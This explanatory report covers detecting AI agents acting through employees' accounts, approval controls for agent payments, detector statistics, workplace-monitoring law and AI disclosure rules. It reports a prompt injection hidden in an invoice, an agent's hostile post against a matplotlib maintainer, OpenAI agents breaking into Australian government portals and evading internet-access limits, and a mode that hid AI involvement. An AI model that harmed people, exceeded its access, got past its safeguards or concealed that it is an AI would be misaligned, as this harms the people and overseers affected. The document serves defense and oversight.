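The software releases the money because the approvals came from different accounts, but nobody has reviewed the payment independently. If hidden text in the invoice deceived the agent at 11:02, the same text will probably deceive it again at 11:06. Giving Alice and Bob separate copies of the agent wouldn't help much, because two copies with the same model and instructions are likely to make the same mistake.

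If the requests to prepare and approve a payment both used delegation tokens, the finance service could compare the agents as well as the users. It could refuse approval by the agent that prepared the payment or by another copy of the same software. For large payments, a simpler rule is to refuse approval by any agent. Neither rule works if the agents impersonate their users.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper by executives of the payment-identity company ChainIT, points out that approvals can also fail when no agent is involved. Two people may approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank, or a supplier's account number may change after approval. Two simultaneous requests can also exceed a spending limit if both are checked against the balance before either payment reduces it.

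Their design ties each approval to one exact payment. The software computes a hash of the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and other details, and the approval applies only to that hash. If an agent changes the account number afterward, the approval is no longer valid. The system also reserves the money before authorizing the payment, so two requests can't spend the same allowance.

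This would prevent an agent from altering payment 1311 after Bob approved it, but not from approving it in Bob's session. To rule that out, the company needs evidence that a human took part in the approval.

### Confirmation by a human

A hardware key or passkey can provide some of that evidence. When Bob's session requests the approval, the finance service sends a random value called a challenge. Once someone touches the key, it signs the challenge along with data that identifies the website. It can also require a PIN or fingerprint. The signed response includes one flag for a person's presence and another for a successful PIN or fingerprint check.

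A touch on the key shows that somebody was at the device, and a fingerprint or PIN is better evidence that it was Bob. But the agent may have chosen the payee, calculated the amount and recommended approval before the prompt appeared. Bob may also have touched the key without reading anything, a habit NIST warns about.

The service also relies on the key to report accurately whether a person is present. A program can imitate a key and set the presence flag itself, so for important payments the service should accept only keys whose manufacturer vouches for them with a signed certificate. Many passkeys that sync between devices don't provide such a certificate.

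An ordinary passkey login doesn't sign any payment details, but the service can tie the signature to a payment by including the payment's hash in the challenge. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the user still depends on the web page to show the right payment, and an agent that controls the page could show a different one. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web specification, partly addresses this by having the browser display the payee and amount in its own window and include them in the signed data. If the agent can control the whole laptop, showing the details on a separate phone would be safer.

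The cryptography can establish which payment a key approved, but not how carefully the key's owner checked the payment. There don't appear to be any controlled studies of how often employees notice a wrong payment prepared by an agent, or of whether sharing an agent makes separation of duties fail more often. Until someone measures this, it seems sensible for the approver to compare the account number with a source the agent didn't supply.

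### Payment mandates

A company can use a signed payment mandate to authorize an agent in advance to make routine payments without a human present. The mandate specifies what the agent may spend, on whose authority and within what limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, introduced mandates for shopping. In its original design, an intent mandate records the user's instructions for a purchase the agent will complete later, and a cart mandate records the exact items and price the user has approved.

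Blackburn and colleagues describe a similar record for companies. A simplified version for the invoice agent might contain:

```json
{
  "granted_by": "alice@example.com",
  "agent": "invoice-agent@example.com",
  "purpose": "pay supplier invoices",
  "payee_account": "supplier account ending 8820",
  "max_per_payment": "EUR 5000",
  "max_per_month": "EUR 20000",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31",
  "may_redelegate": false
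}
```

The agent could pay a €4,800 invoice to this account without anyone's approval. If the supplier gave a new account number, as in the earlier invoice trace, the payment would fall outside the mandate. The ChainIT design requires a person with independent authority to approve the exact payment with a biometric check if the payee is new, the destination has changed or the amount is higher.

The finance service also has to check that the mandate is still valid when the agent tries to pay. Alice may have left the company or lost her authority to approve payments since she signed it, and her signature would not show that.

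A valid mandate is good evidence of who authorized the agent and what limits they set, but it doesn't show that the invoice was genuine or that the agent made a particular payment. Linking a payment to the agent also requires a token bound to the agent's own key, as with DPoP.

Mandates also do nothing about an agent that pays through Alice's ordinary session, unless the finance service requires a mandate or a human confirmation for every payment. ChainIT's paper describes an architecture and an illustrative scenario, not a controlled trial, so the case for this arrangement also rests on its design.

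## Deciding what a suspicious signal proves

A finance service can refuse a payment that falls outside its mandate without knowing whether a person or an agent requested it, but an investigator needs evidence to conclude that an agent acted. Detectors and logs usually provide only a signal, such as a high score or an account that is active all night. How much that signal proves depends on how often people also produce it and how common agent actions are.

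### What one flag is worth

Suppose a company runs a detector with 70% recall and a 9% false-positive rate on 1,000 actions. Agents performed 59 of the actions in one case, the same share as in the commits that *Agent or Human?* tested, and only 5 in the other.

| | 59 agent actions | 5 agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions flagged | 41 | 3.5 on average |
| Human actions flagged | 85 | 90 |
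| Precision | 33% | 4% |

The detector makes about the same number of mistakes in both cases, but in the second there is almost nothing for it to find.

Real commits show the same effect. XGBoost, one of the commit detectors, ranked Devin's commits above human ones more reliably (ROC AUC 0.904) than it did Claude Code's (0.786). But the test included at most 75 commits by Devin and more than 2.5 million by people. When the researchers compared each agent separately with the human commits, 15.6% of the flags were correct for Claude Code and less than 0.1% for Devin.

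The relevant base rate is the one for the group under suspicion. If agents make half of the commits in Alice's team, a flag from the hypothetical detector is right 89% of the time, but a flag in a team with no access to agents is almost always wrong.

A company rarely knows its base rate, but it can estimate one from the number of flags. With 126 flags in 1,000 actions:

```text
base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)
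          = (0.126 − 0.09) / (0.70 − 0.09)
          = 0.059
```

The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 12% instead of 9%, the same 126 flags would imply a base rate of only 1%. A company that takes its detector's error rates from a vendor's brochure could easily be off by those three percentage points.

### Adding a second signal

Odds make it easier to combine signals. The odds that an agent performed an action are the number of agent actions divided by the number of human actions. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the signal appears when an agent acted as when a person did.

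```text
odds before any signal       59 / 941              = 0.063
likelihood ratio of a flag   0.70 / 0.09           = 7.8
odds after the flag          0.063 × 7.8           = 0.49   (33%)
odds after a second signal
  ten times likelier
  under an agent             0.49 × 10             = 4.9    (83%)
```

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose the second signal comes from the employee's laptop and appears in 60% of agent actions and 6% of human ones. Of the 41 agent actions the detector flagged, about 25 also have the laptop signal. Of the 85 human actions it flagged, about 5 do. Agents therefore performed about 25 of the 30 actions that have both signals.

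Requiring both signals gives more certainty but catches only 25 of the 59 agent actions. If the investigator checks the laptop and the signal isn't there, the probability that an agent performed the action falls from 33% to 17%. Where agents performed only 5 actions in 1,000, the probability is just 28% even with both signals present, because agent actions are so rare.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. Among actions by people, and separately among actions by agents, the second signal must be equally common whether or not the first detector raised a flag. Two signals from the same source usually aren't independent. Suppose the first detector reacts to long commit messages and the second to messages with bulleted lists. Alice writes long messages with bulleted lists, so she sets off both. If the second detector also flags 90% of the human commits that the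 first wrongly flagged and 95% of the agent commits that it correctly flagged, the second signal raises the probability that an agent made the commit from 33% to 34%.

Alice's twenty flagged commits aren't independent signals, because she wrote them all in the same style. An investigator who treats them as independent will become almost certain of something the evidence barely supports.

Signals from different systems are more likely to be independent, but they can still have a common cause. If Alice wrote an ordinary script to file her expenses, the finance service would receive requests at a machine's pace and her laptop would show a program starting a shell. Together these would be strong evidence that a program acted, but they wouldn't show that a language model was involved, because an ordinary script could produce the same signals as an agent.

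A company can measure the likelihood ratio by checking how often the signal appears in known agent actions and in known human ones. If it appears in 60 of 100 agent actions and in none of 100 human ones, the true rate among people could still be about 3%, so the safe ratio to use is 20 (60% divided by 3%) rather than infinity.

### Building an activity timeline

A timeline puts everything an account did in order, so that an investigator can judge whether one person could have done it. Building one takes five steps:

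1. Export the account's events from every system that recorded them, and write down who controls each record. Git takes a commit's date from the committer's own computer, where the user can set it to anything. GitHub itself records when a pull request arrived.
2. Convert all the times to one time zone. Events that appear in two systems show how far their clocks differ.
3. Mark the events that answered somebody else, such as replies to comments, because their timing partly depends on the other person.
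4. Find the longest break and the usual interval between events. An empty hour may mean that the account was idle or that a log is missing.
5. Compare the result with the same account's earlier months and with the owner's normal working hours.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked three experts how to recognize AI systems acting outside human control. All three doubted that timing was a reliable sign. Attackers learned long ago to add random delays to their programs, and an agent could also work in the daytime and stop at night. An agent with no deadline might resemble a person without trying to. The paper rates nonstop activity as having low detection value.

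Their objection applies mainly when the pattern is absent. Activity during ordinary hours proves almost nothing, especially since an agent that Alice starts at her desk works when she does. Days of activity without a break are still hard to explain if only one person was at the keyboard.

The three experts preferred to look at what the actor produced. They considered it suspicious if an actor did far more than the task required or applied great skill to a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this on real incidents. It might wrongly flag people in code review, since the commit detectors already misclassify thorough programmers as agents.

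### An account active for 59 hours

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The account then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and gatekeeping.

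*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's first report, which treats the account as an agent from the start. There was little reason to doubt this, since the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had published a post complaining that AI agents weren't welcome as contributors. It was unclear who was responsible for the agent, because it ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer without registering.

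Shambaugh asked readers to help analyze the account's activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh then built a fuller timeline, which is in a later post, also in the AI Incident Database. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile post appeared 8 hours into that period.

Shambaugh rightly took this as good evidence that the agent was operating autonomously. One person can't keep up a regular pace for 59 hours. A fixed script could, but it couldn't research a particular maintainer's history and write an essay about it. Several people working in shifts could have done both, though that seems like a lot of effort for an account that fixed minor bugs.

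The timeline is much weaker evidence about who decided on the post. If the operator had spent two minutes in the eighth hour telling the agent to retaliate, the record would look the same. Willison (2026) considered the behavior plausible for an OpenClaw agent but noted that an operator could easily prompt it while staying in full control (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a blog entry that shares its title with Shambaugh's). The 59-hour timeline is about equally likely whether the operator ordered the post or the agent chose to write it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Shambaugh also said it was unclear which had happened.

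The timeline also didn't show where the operator was. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can suggest a time zone when a person is typing. But the agent was often replying to other people, and Shambaugh concluded that the plot mostly reflected when American users were online.

The agent's own statement was no help. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advised against giving the statement much weight.

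The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the fourth part of Shambaugh's series. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It had instructions to blog frequently and to set itself reminders for almost everything, including checking for and responding to mentions. The operator's own messages were usually short, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

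The operator's description of the setup is believable because a program that wakes itself on a schedule would act at regular intervals all night, as the timeline had already shown. The more important claim is that the operator neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. No independent record supports this, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have reason to say the same. The wording is also careless. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently missing a "not".

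The agent's instruction file and the operator's messages would be better evidence. The model providers might hold copies of some of them, but the operator had switched between several providers so that no single company saw everything.

As a test, Shambaugh asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Passing shows that the claimant can control the account, but it doesn't reveal their name or what they told the agent to do.

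### The disputed open-tv request

A contributor to open-tv, an open-source media player, submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer had no timeline or admission to work with, but closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. None of the commits carried an agent's mark, and *Agent or Human?*, which describes the dispute, concludes that the available evidence doesn't resolve it.

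More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but they had all seen the same pull request. Unless some of them knew how the contributor worked, their votes together count as only one signal.

The size of the 8,770-line change is suspicious, though less so than it seems. In the study's commits from the same period, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21. The change is far outside the normal range for both. People also sometimes work alone for months and submit everything at once.

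The two accounts may be compatible. Modern autocompletion can write whole functions, so a person who accepted hundreds of suggestions could produce largely AI-generated code without running an agent. The contributor's denial doesn't help settle the question, because an honest contributor and a dishonest one would both make it.

The maintainer cannot access the records that could settle the matter, such as the editor's local history or an AI provider's usage log. A researcher building a dataset should therefore leave this request unlabeled. Labeling it as human because it has no mark would be as arbitrary as labeling it as an agent's because of the votes.

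### Intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In several intrusions in 2026, the affected organizations had no employee to suspect because the intruders were OpenAI's agents, which reached outside websites during the company's training and testing. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June and that the company responded badly.

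The best-documented case involves the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

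| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
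| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI was first to notice the incident, in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia learned of it from the email, which OpenAI had sent to an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, also dates the breach to June, its discovery to August and the notice to September.

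Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but at least 29 days passed between its internal record and its email. Slow notification also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator. In 117 of them, or 71%, the agency had known about the breach for 50 days or more before reporting it. The comparison is loose, because the agency was notifying a regulator, while OpenAI was notifying the organization its agent had entered.

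The practical problem for other organizations is how long they keep their logs. A website that deletes its request logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account when the email came on day 83.

People then disagreed about what the agent had done. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 25 that archived code from the portal sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The agent might just have followed the site's directions, and the files it allegedly wrote to the server might have been charts that the portal generated for every visitor. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

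The archived code shows that one way into the system was open, but not how the agent got in, and the copy dates from April 2025, 14 months before the breach. OpenAI's email, as quoted by Information Age, describes more than guest access. It says the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions, then read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Services Australia's own tests confirmed a vulnerability. The evidence now favors a real intrusion, although the only description of the agent's steps still comes from OpenAI, which ran it. The same email says OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

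Outsiders found other incidents without access to internal logs. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access, and the records preserved tens of thousands of their requests. These included attempts to break into three providers of public data: the Australian health institute, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the website Data USA. All appear to have failed.

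Cable and colleagues link two of these attempts to agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They don't directly link the New Mexico attempt to those agents. They are more confident in the evidence from March 2026 onward than in the simpler requests from November 2025.

The three matching features are not fully independent. If two companies gave their agents the same research question, the agents would visit the same websites, and agents that meet the same obstacle may try the same ways around it. The timing is harder to explain as coincidence, because much of the activity dropped sharply on the same day that the known agents stopped posting on a public wiki. OpenAI provided better corroboration when it told Martin's publication, The Record, that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. It based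 that statement on its internal review, a separate source from the public scans.

Comparing dates also shows that the attempts on the health institute in the scan records can't be the failed attempts that sent the agent to the Medicare portal. The Medicare breach happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still the evening of June 18 in UTC, while the scan records date the attempts on the institute to June 20 and 21. The public records therefore seem to have missed the earlier attempts entirely.

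Public records are better evidence that something happened than that nothing else did. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) investigated the same activity for 48 hours using only public data. They found that agents had entered staging environments, where developers test websites before release. But some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so the investigators couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report two more failed attempts and no access to non-public information, but they limit this finding to the datasets they searched. Two days later, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed a further intrusion.

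### Choosing a response

A company often has to respond before it knows whether an agent acted. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the probability p that an agent acted, the benefit b of responding if one did, and the cost c of doing the same to a person who did nothing wrong. It is worthwhile when:

```text
p × b > (1 − p) × c,   or equivalently   p > c / (b + c)
```

Suppose finding an unlogged agent is worth €50 to the company, and asking Alice about a commit costs €5 of everyone's time if there turns out to be no agent. Asking is then worthwhile at any probability above 9%, so a single flag, which puts the probability at 33%, is enough. Suspending her account for a day would cost €400 in lost work if there were no agent, so it would require a probability of 89%.

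When more money is at stake, a lower probability can justify suspending an agent. If the agent may be about to send €4,800 to a fraudulent account, suspension pays off even if the probability is only 8%. But holding that payment for an hour might prevent the same loss for €20. The company should usually look for the cheapest step that stops the harm before asking how certain it is.

| Response | When it makes sense | Effect on a person flagged by mistake |
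|---|---|---|
| Ask the account's owner | After a single flag | A short conversation |
| Require a mark | Always, for everyone | One more line to fill in |
| Request confirmation | When the action is costly or hard to reverse | A delay |
| Suspend a credential | When independent records agree, or harm is under way | Lost access to work |

The question to the owner should be neutral, such as "Did a tool make this change?", because two of every three people asked after a flag that is right 33% of the time did the work themselves. Canale and Soulis's detector automates this step by displaying a notice. If 80% of people who used an agent admit it and nobody else does, a "no" lowers the probability that an agent was used from 33% to 9%. It doesn't reach zero, partly because some owners don't know what their agents have done. Asking in person is safer, because an agent that handles Alice's email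 might answer for her, as the matplotlib agent's operator had told it to do.

Requiring a mark avoids having to judge individuals. Matplotlib's rule goes a little further and requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. A maintainer can apply this rule by asking the contributor to explain the change, without proving who typed it. Under such a rule, the open-tv maintainer could have asked for an explanation or a smaller request and left authorship open. Contributors can paste in an explanation that a model wrote, so the rule works best when the maintainer asks follow-up questions.

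Requests for confirmation, such as a hardware-key check on large payments, don't depend on identifying an agent either. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed one software engineer who thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, and who recommended applying the same security controls to both. That advice suits payments well, but it is less useful after something has gone wrong, when the company has to decide whether to retrain an employee or repair software.

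Before suspending a credential, the company should copy the relevant logs, because evidence on a laptop can disappear within minutes. It should then suspend the narrowest credential that will stop the activity. If that credential is Alice's own, somebody needs the authority to restore her access the same day.

Sometimes the harmed organization doesn't control the credential. Matplotlib's maintainers could close a pull request, but only GitHub or the operator could stop the account, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the hostile post. Services Australia had no credential to suspend because OpenAI's agent had entered without an account. It could only repair the portal, which was offline by September 25.

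## Privacy, worker monitoring and duties to disclose

Most evidence that an agent acted is also evidence about the employee whose account or laptop it used. A company that scans 200 laptops and finds agents on 10 of them has also collected data about the 190 people who weren't running one. How much it learns about them depends on the detection method, and in some countries that amount determines whether the company may use the method.

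### What each method collects

The main methods rank roughly as follows, from the least intrusive to the most:

| Method | What the company stores | What it can reveal about an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Each agent's name, owner and purpose | Which agents she answers for |
| Delegation tokens and provenance logs | The agent's actions, with her name and the time | What she delegated, and when |
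| Software and configuration inventory | Installed programs, tool servers, model addresses | Which tools she has, including private ones |
| Process and connection scans | Running programs and the services they contact | When she works, and with which tools |
| Traffic recording | Size, direction and time of every packet | Which agents she uses, and for what kind of task |
| Input timing | Time of every keystroke, click and pointer movement | Her pace and breaks, possibly an injury or disability |
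| Message text | Emails, tickets and commit messages | Her opinions and relationships |
| Prompts and full keystrokes | Everything she types, including drafts and passwords | Questions she would never ask a colleague |

Which monitoring method reveals the most about workers depends partly on settings. A script that measures typing rhythm needs only the time of each keystroke, so it can discard the letters before storing anything. A provenance log that keeps every argument value may reveal more than a process scan, because the values can include the text of an email or a patient's name. But the log covers only the work an employee gives to an agent, not messages the employee writes without it.

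The less intrusive methods also tend to provide better evidence. A token with an "act" field identifies the agent without recording anything about the work an employee does by hand, whereas a text detector has to scan everyone's email and still makes many mistakes on short messages. Prompts are an exception because they can show exactly what an employee told an agent to do, but may also contain questions about the employee's health or manager. A company should therefore open them only to investigate a specific incident.

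### What metadata gives away

Metadata can be revealing even if nobody reads a message. Zhang and colleagues, whose AgentPrint system recognizes agents from encrypted traffic, also tested whether the agents a person uses reveal that person's occupation. They took 923 occupations from O*NET, a US database of jobs and their tasks, and grouped them into 12 categories. They simulated six users for each occupation and collected traffic from 55 agents. A table listed scores for how closely each agent matched each category, and the system combined those scores with a user's history to guess that user's category.

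| Users | Right category among the top three guesses |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in the 551 occupations with more exposure to language models | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users in all 923 occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real participants | 69.1% |

Three random guesses among 12 categories would include the right one 25% of the time. Always naming the three largest categories might do better, so the advantage over a sensible guess is probably smaller than the 25% baseline suggests. The result for real people came from their preferences among agents. It supports the link between agents and occupations, but it doesn't test the whole method on traffic recorded at work.

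An employer already knows Alice's occupation. Zhang and colleagues chose to infer occupation because good data on it exist. They argue, but did not test, that usage patterns could also expose health conditions or political views. For example, repeated use of a diagnostic agent might suggest an illness, and use of an agent that writes job applications might suggest that Alice is about to leave. Their inferences of occupation became more accurate as a user's history included more agents, so months of monitoring would reveal more than a day of it.

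Scanning a laptop every hour raises a milder form of the same problem. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their detector's findings build up a timeline of when an employee works with an agent. Eight scans a day over 220 working days would produce up to 1,760 dated observations per person each year. Their optional company-wide report lists tools without user names, but they advise treating it as personal data too, because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

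### What European law asks of an employer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers monitoring at work, and national labor law adds to it. Canale and Soulis work through both for their detector, with France as the national example. Before turning on a detector, an employer there has to settle several questions:

1. What is the monitoring for? Under the GDPR, a company that collects data to find unapproved agents can't simply reuse it to measure who works hardest.
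2. What legal basis does the company have? The usual one is its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent rarely works, because few employees can freely refuse. When Alice ticks the box on the detector's notice, she acknowledges information and doesn't consent to anything.
3. Is the monitoring necessary? The company may collect only the data it needs and must check whether a less intrusive method would do.
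4. Is it proportionate to the aim? The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.
5. Do employees know about it? French law prohibits collecting personal information about employees through a device the employer hasn't told them about.
6. Does it need an impact assessment? The GDPR requires this written analysis when monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume that an hourly sensor on every laptop needs one.
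7. Has the company consulted its workers' representatives? In France, a company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces the monitoring.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. A company that automatically disciplined everyone who scored above a detector's threshold could break this rule.

### An hourly scan and a keystroke recorder

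To find unregistered agents, the company could use either Canale and Soulis's hourly scan, which includes a notice to the user, or software that continuously records every keystroke.

The scan is arguably necessary, because a registry can't list an agent that nobody registered. It also collects little. The detector records tool names and, if a setting redirects an agent's model requests, only the host name of the new address. It reads no documents and stores no passwords. The timeline is the hardest part to justify, but the company can limit the harm by deleting findings after a few weeks and restricting who may search them.

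Alice learns about the monitoring from the notice at a useful moment, but the company must still give all employees general information beforehand. This requirement also applies to the detector's silent mode, which Canale and Soulis would use only after the company has informed and consulted its workforce. If the company takes these steps, the scan would probably be lawful in France.

The keystroke recorder would probably fail on both necessity and proportionality because it continuously captures everything typed, including passwords and private messages. Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled on a similar program in July 2017. An employer had installed a keylogger on a web developer's computer and dismissed the developer for doing private work. The court refused to let the employer use the recordings because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it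 began recording. The case predates the GDPR, but the court applied the same kind of proportionality test.

The company could more easily defend narrower monitoring that records only input timing, only on the page where employees release large payments, and deletes the data within a day. It would still have to explain why it didn't instead require a hardware key, which collects much less data and can stop an agent from releasing a payment on its own.

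A classifier trained on employees' typing may be subject to further duties under the EU AI Act, which treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. It's debatable whether a program that only separates people from agents evaluates anyone, but it's harder to argue that it doesn't if managers see the scores. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

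### Fewer limits in the United States

US federal law has no general requirement that workplace monitoring be necessary or proportionate. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, with exceptions for consent and for the provider of the communication system. Employers often obtain consent by having new employees sign a policy.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, and New York also requires new employees to acknowledge the notice. An employer can comply with these laws even if a less intrusive method would have worked. California is closer to the European approach. Its consumer privacy law, which also protects employees of larger businesses, limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. A unionized employer may have to bargain before it introduces new monitoring.

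With a signed notice, a company could therefore probably run the keystroke recorder on its own computers in New York, but almost certainly not in France. Even where it is legal, the recorder may not be a good detector, because the studies of typing and mouse movement tested too few people to rule out a high rate of false alarms.

### When an agent must identify itself in the EU

Companies would have less reason to monitor people if agents had to identify themselves. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this of some agents since August 2, 2026, and the AI Omnibus left the substance of the duty unchanged. The Commission and national authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

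Two of the article's duties matter most for agents. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Both duties therefore now apply to old and new systems.

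The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This includes a company that builds an agent for its own staff. It's less clear who the provider is when an employee writes a forty-line agent without telling anyone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give the most detailed reading of the duty to disclose. Under them, an agent able to interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with a person must design the agent to identify itself wherever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

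For the invoice agent, the guidelines lead to quite different results depending on what it does:

| What the agent does | Duty under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Answers a supplier's accountant by itself | It must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it acts |
| Drafts a reply that Alice properly reviews and sends | No duty to announce an AI interaction |
| Calls the finance service's software | None, if the output isn't intended to reach a person |
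| Clicks through the finance service in Alice's browser | No mark on the browser actions |
| Edits the configuration file with suppliers' accounts | No mark, because configuration code counts as source code |

In the first case, the proposed "Agent-of" email field wouldn't be enough by itself, because the guidelines require marks that people can see at the point of interaction and most mail programs hide such fields. A label at the top of the message would work. In the second case, Alice has to check the reply, because the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty.

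Article 50(1) has an exception for interactions that are obviously with an AI. The guidelines apply it to an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, and to code-review chatbots available only to professional developers. The exception doesn't cover everything that happens inside a company. If Alice's agent posts a comment on a ticket under her name and Bob answers it, Bob has no reason to think he is talking to software, so the agent should probably identify itself to him.

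The same reasoning applies to open-source projects, because the guidelines list coding agents that can interact directly with people. A human maintainer may reply to a pull request, so an agent that submits one and handles the discussion alone would probably have to disclose that it is an AI. An instruction like the one in Claude Code's Undercover Mode, which prohibited any mention of AI, would be hard to reconcile with this duty unless a person reviewed and sent each message.

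Article 50 of the EU AI Act is of limited use to an investigator because it requires disclosure to people who interact with the agent, but not in logs. An agent can tell every supplier that it is an AI and still leave a payment record that names only a human employee.

### State bot laws

US states have passed narrower rules, mostly to protect consumers and voters. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

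The California law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions are not a person's. If Alice and her agent share an account and she does much of the work, the account probably isn't a bot under this definition. The law covers only public-facing websites and applications, so it doesn't apply to a company's internal ticketing system.

Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it unprompted in certain high-risk interactions. A 2025 Maine law prohibits businesses from using an AI chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they disclose it. Neither law gives an employer a way to find AI agents among its own staff.

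### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed agent centered on hacking law. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and allow them only on the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's browser, Comet, shopped in customers' logged-in accounts without identifying its agent, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish this activity from a human customer's.

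Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled that order because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers.

Smith's opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) relied on how Comet works. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or company. The court treated the agent as a tool and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose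 ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Perplexity had decided not to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have identified its agent to Amazon. Smith described this decision as the core of the dispute, but the court did not rely on it in ruling on access. The court limited its decision to the facts before it, leaving open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the website. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

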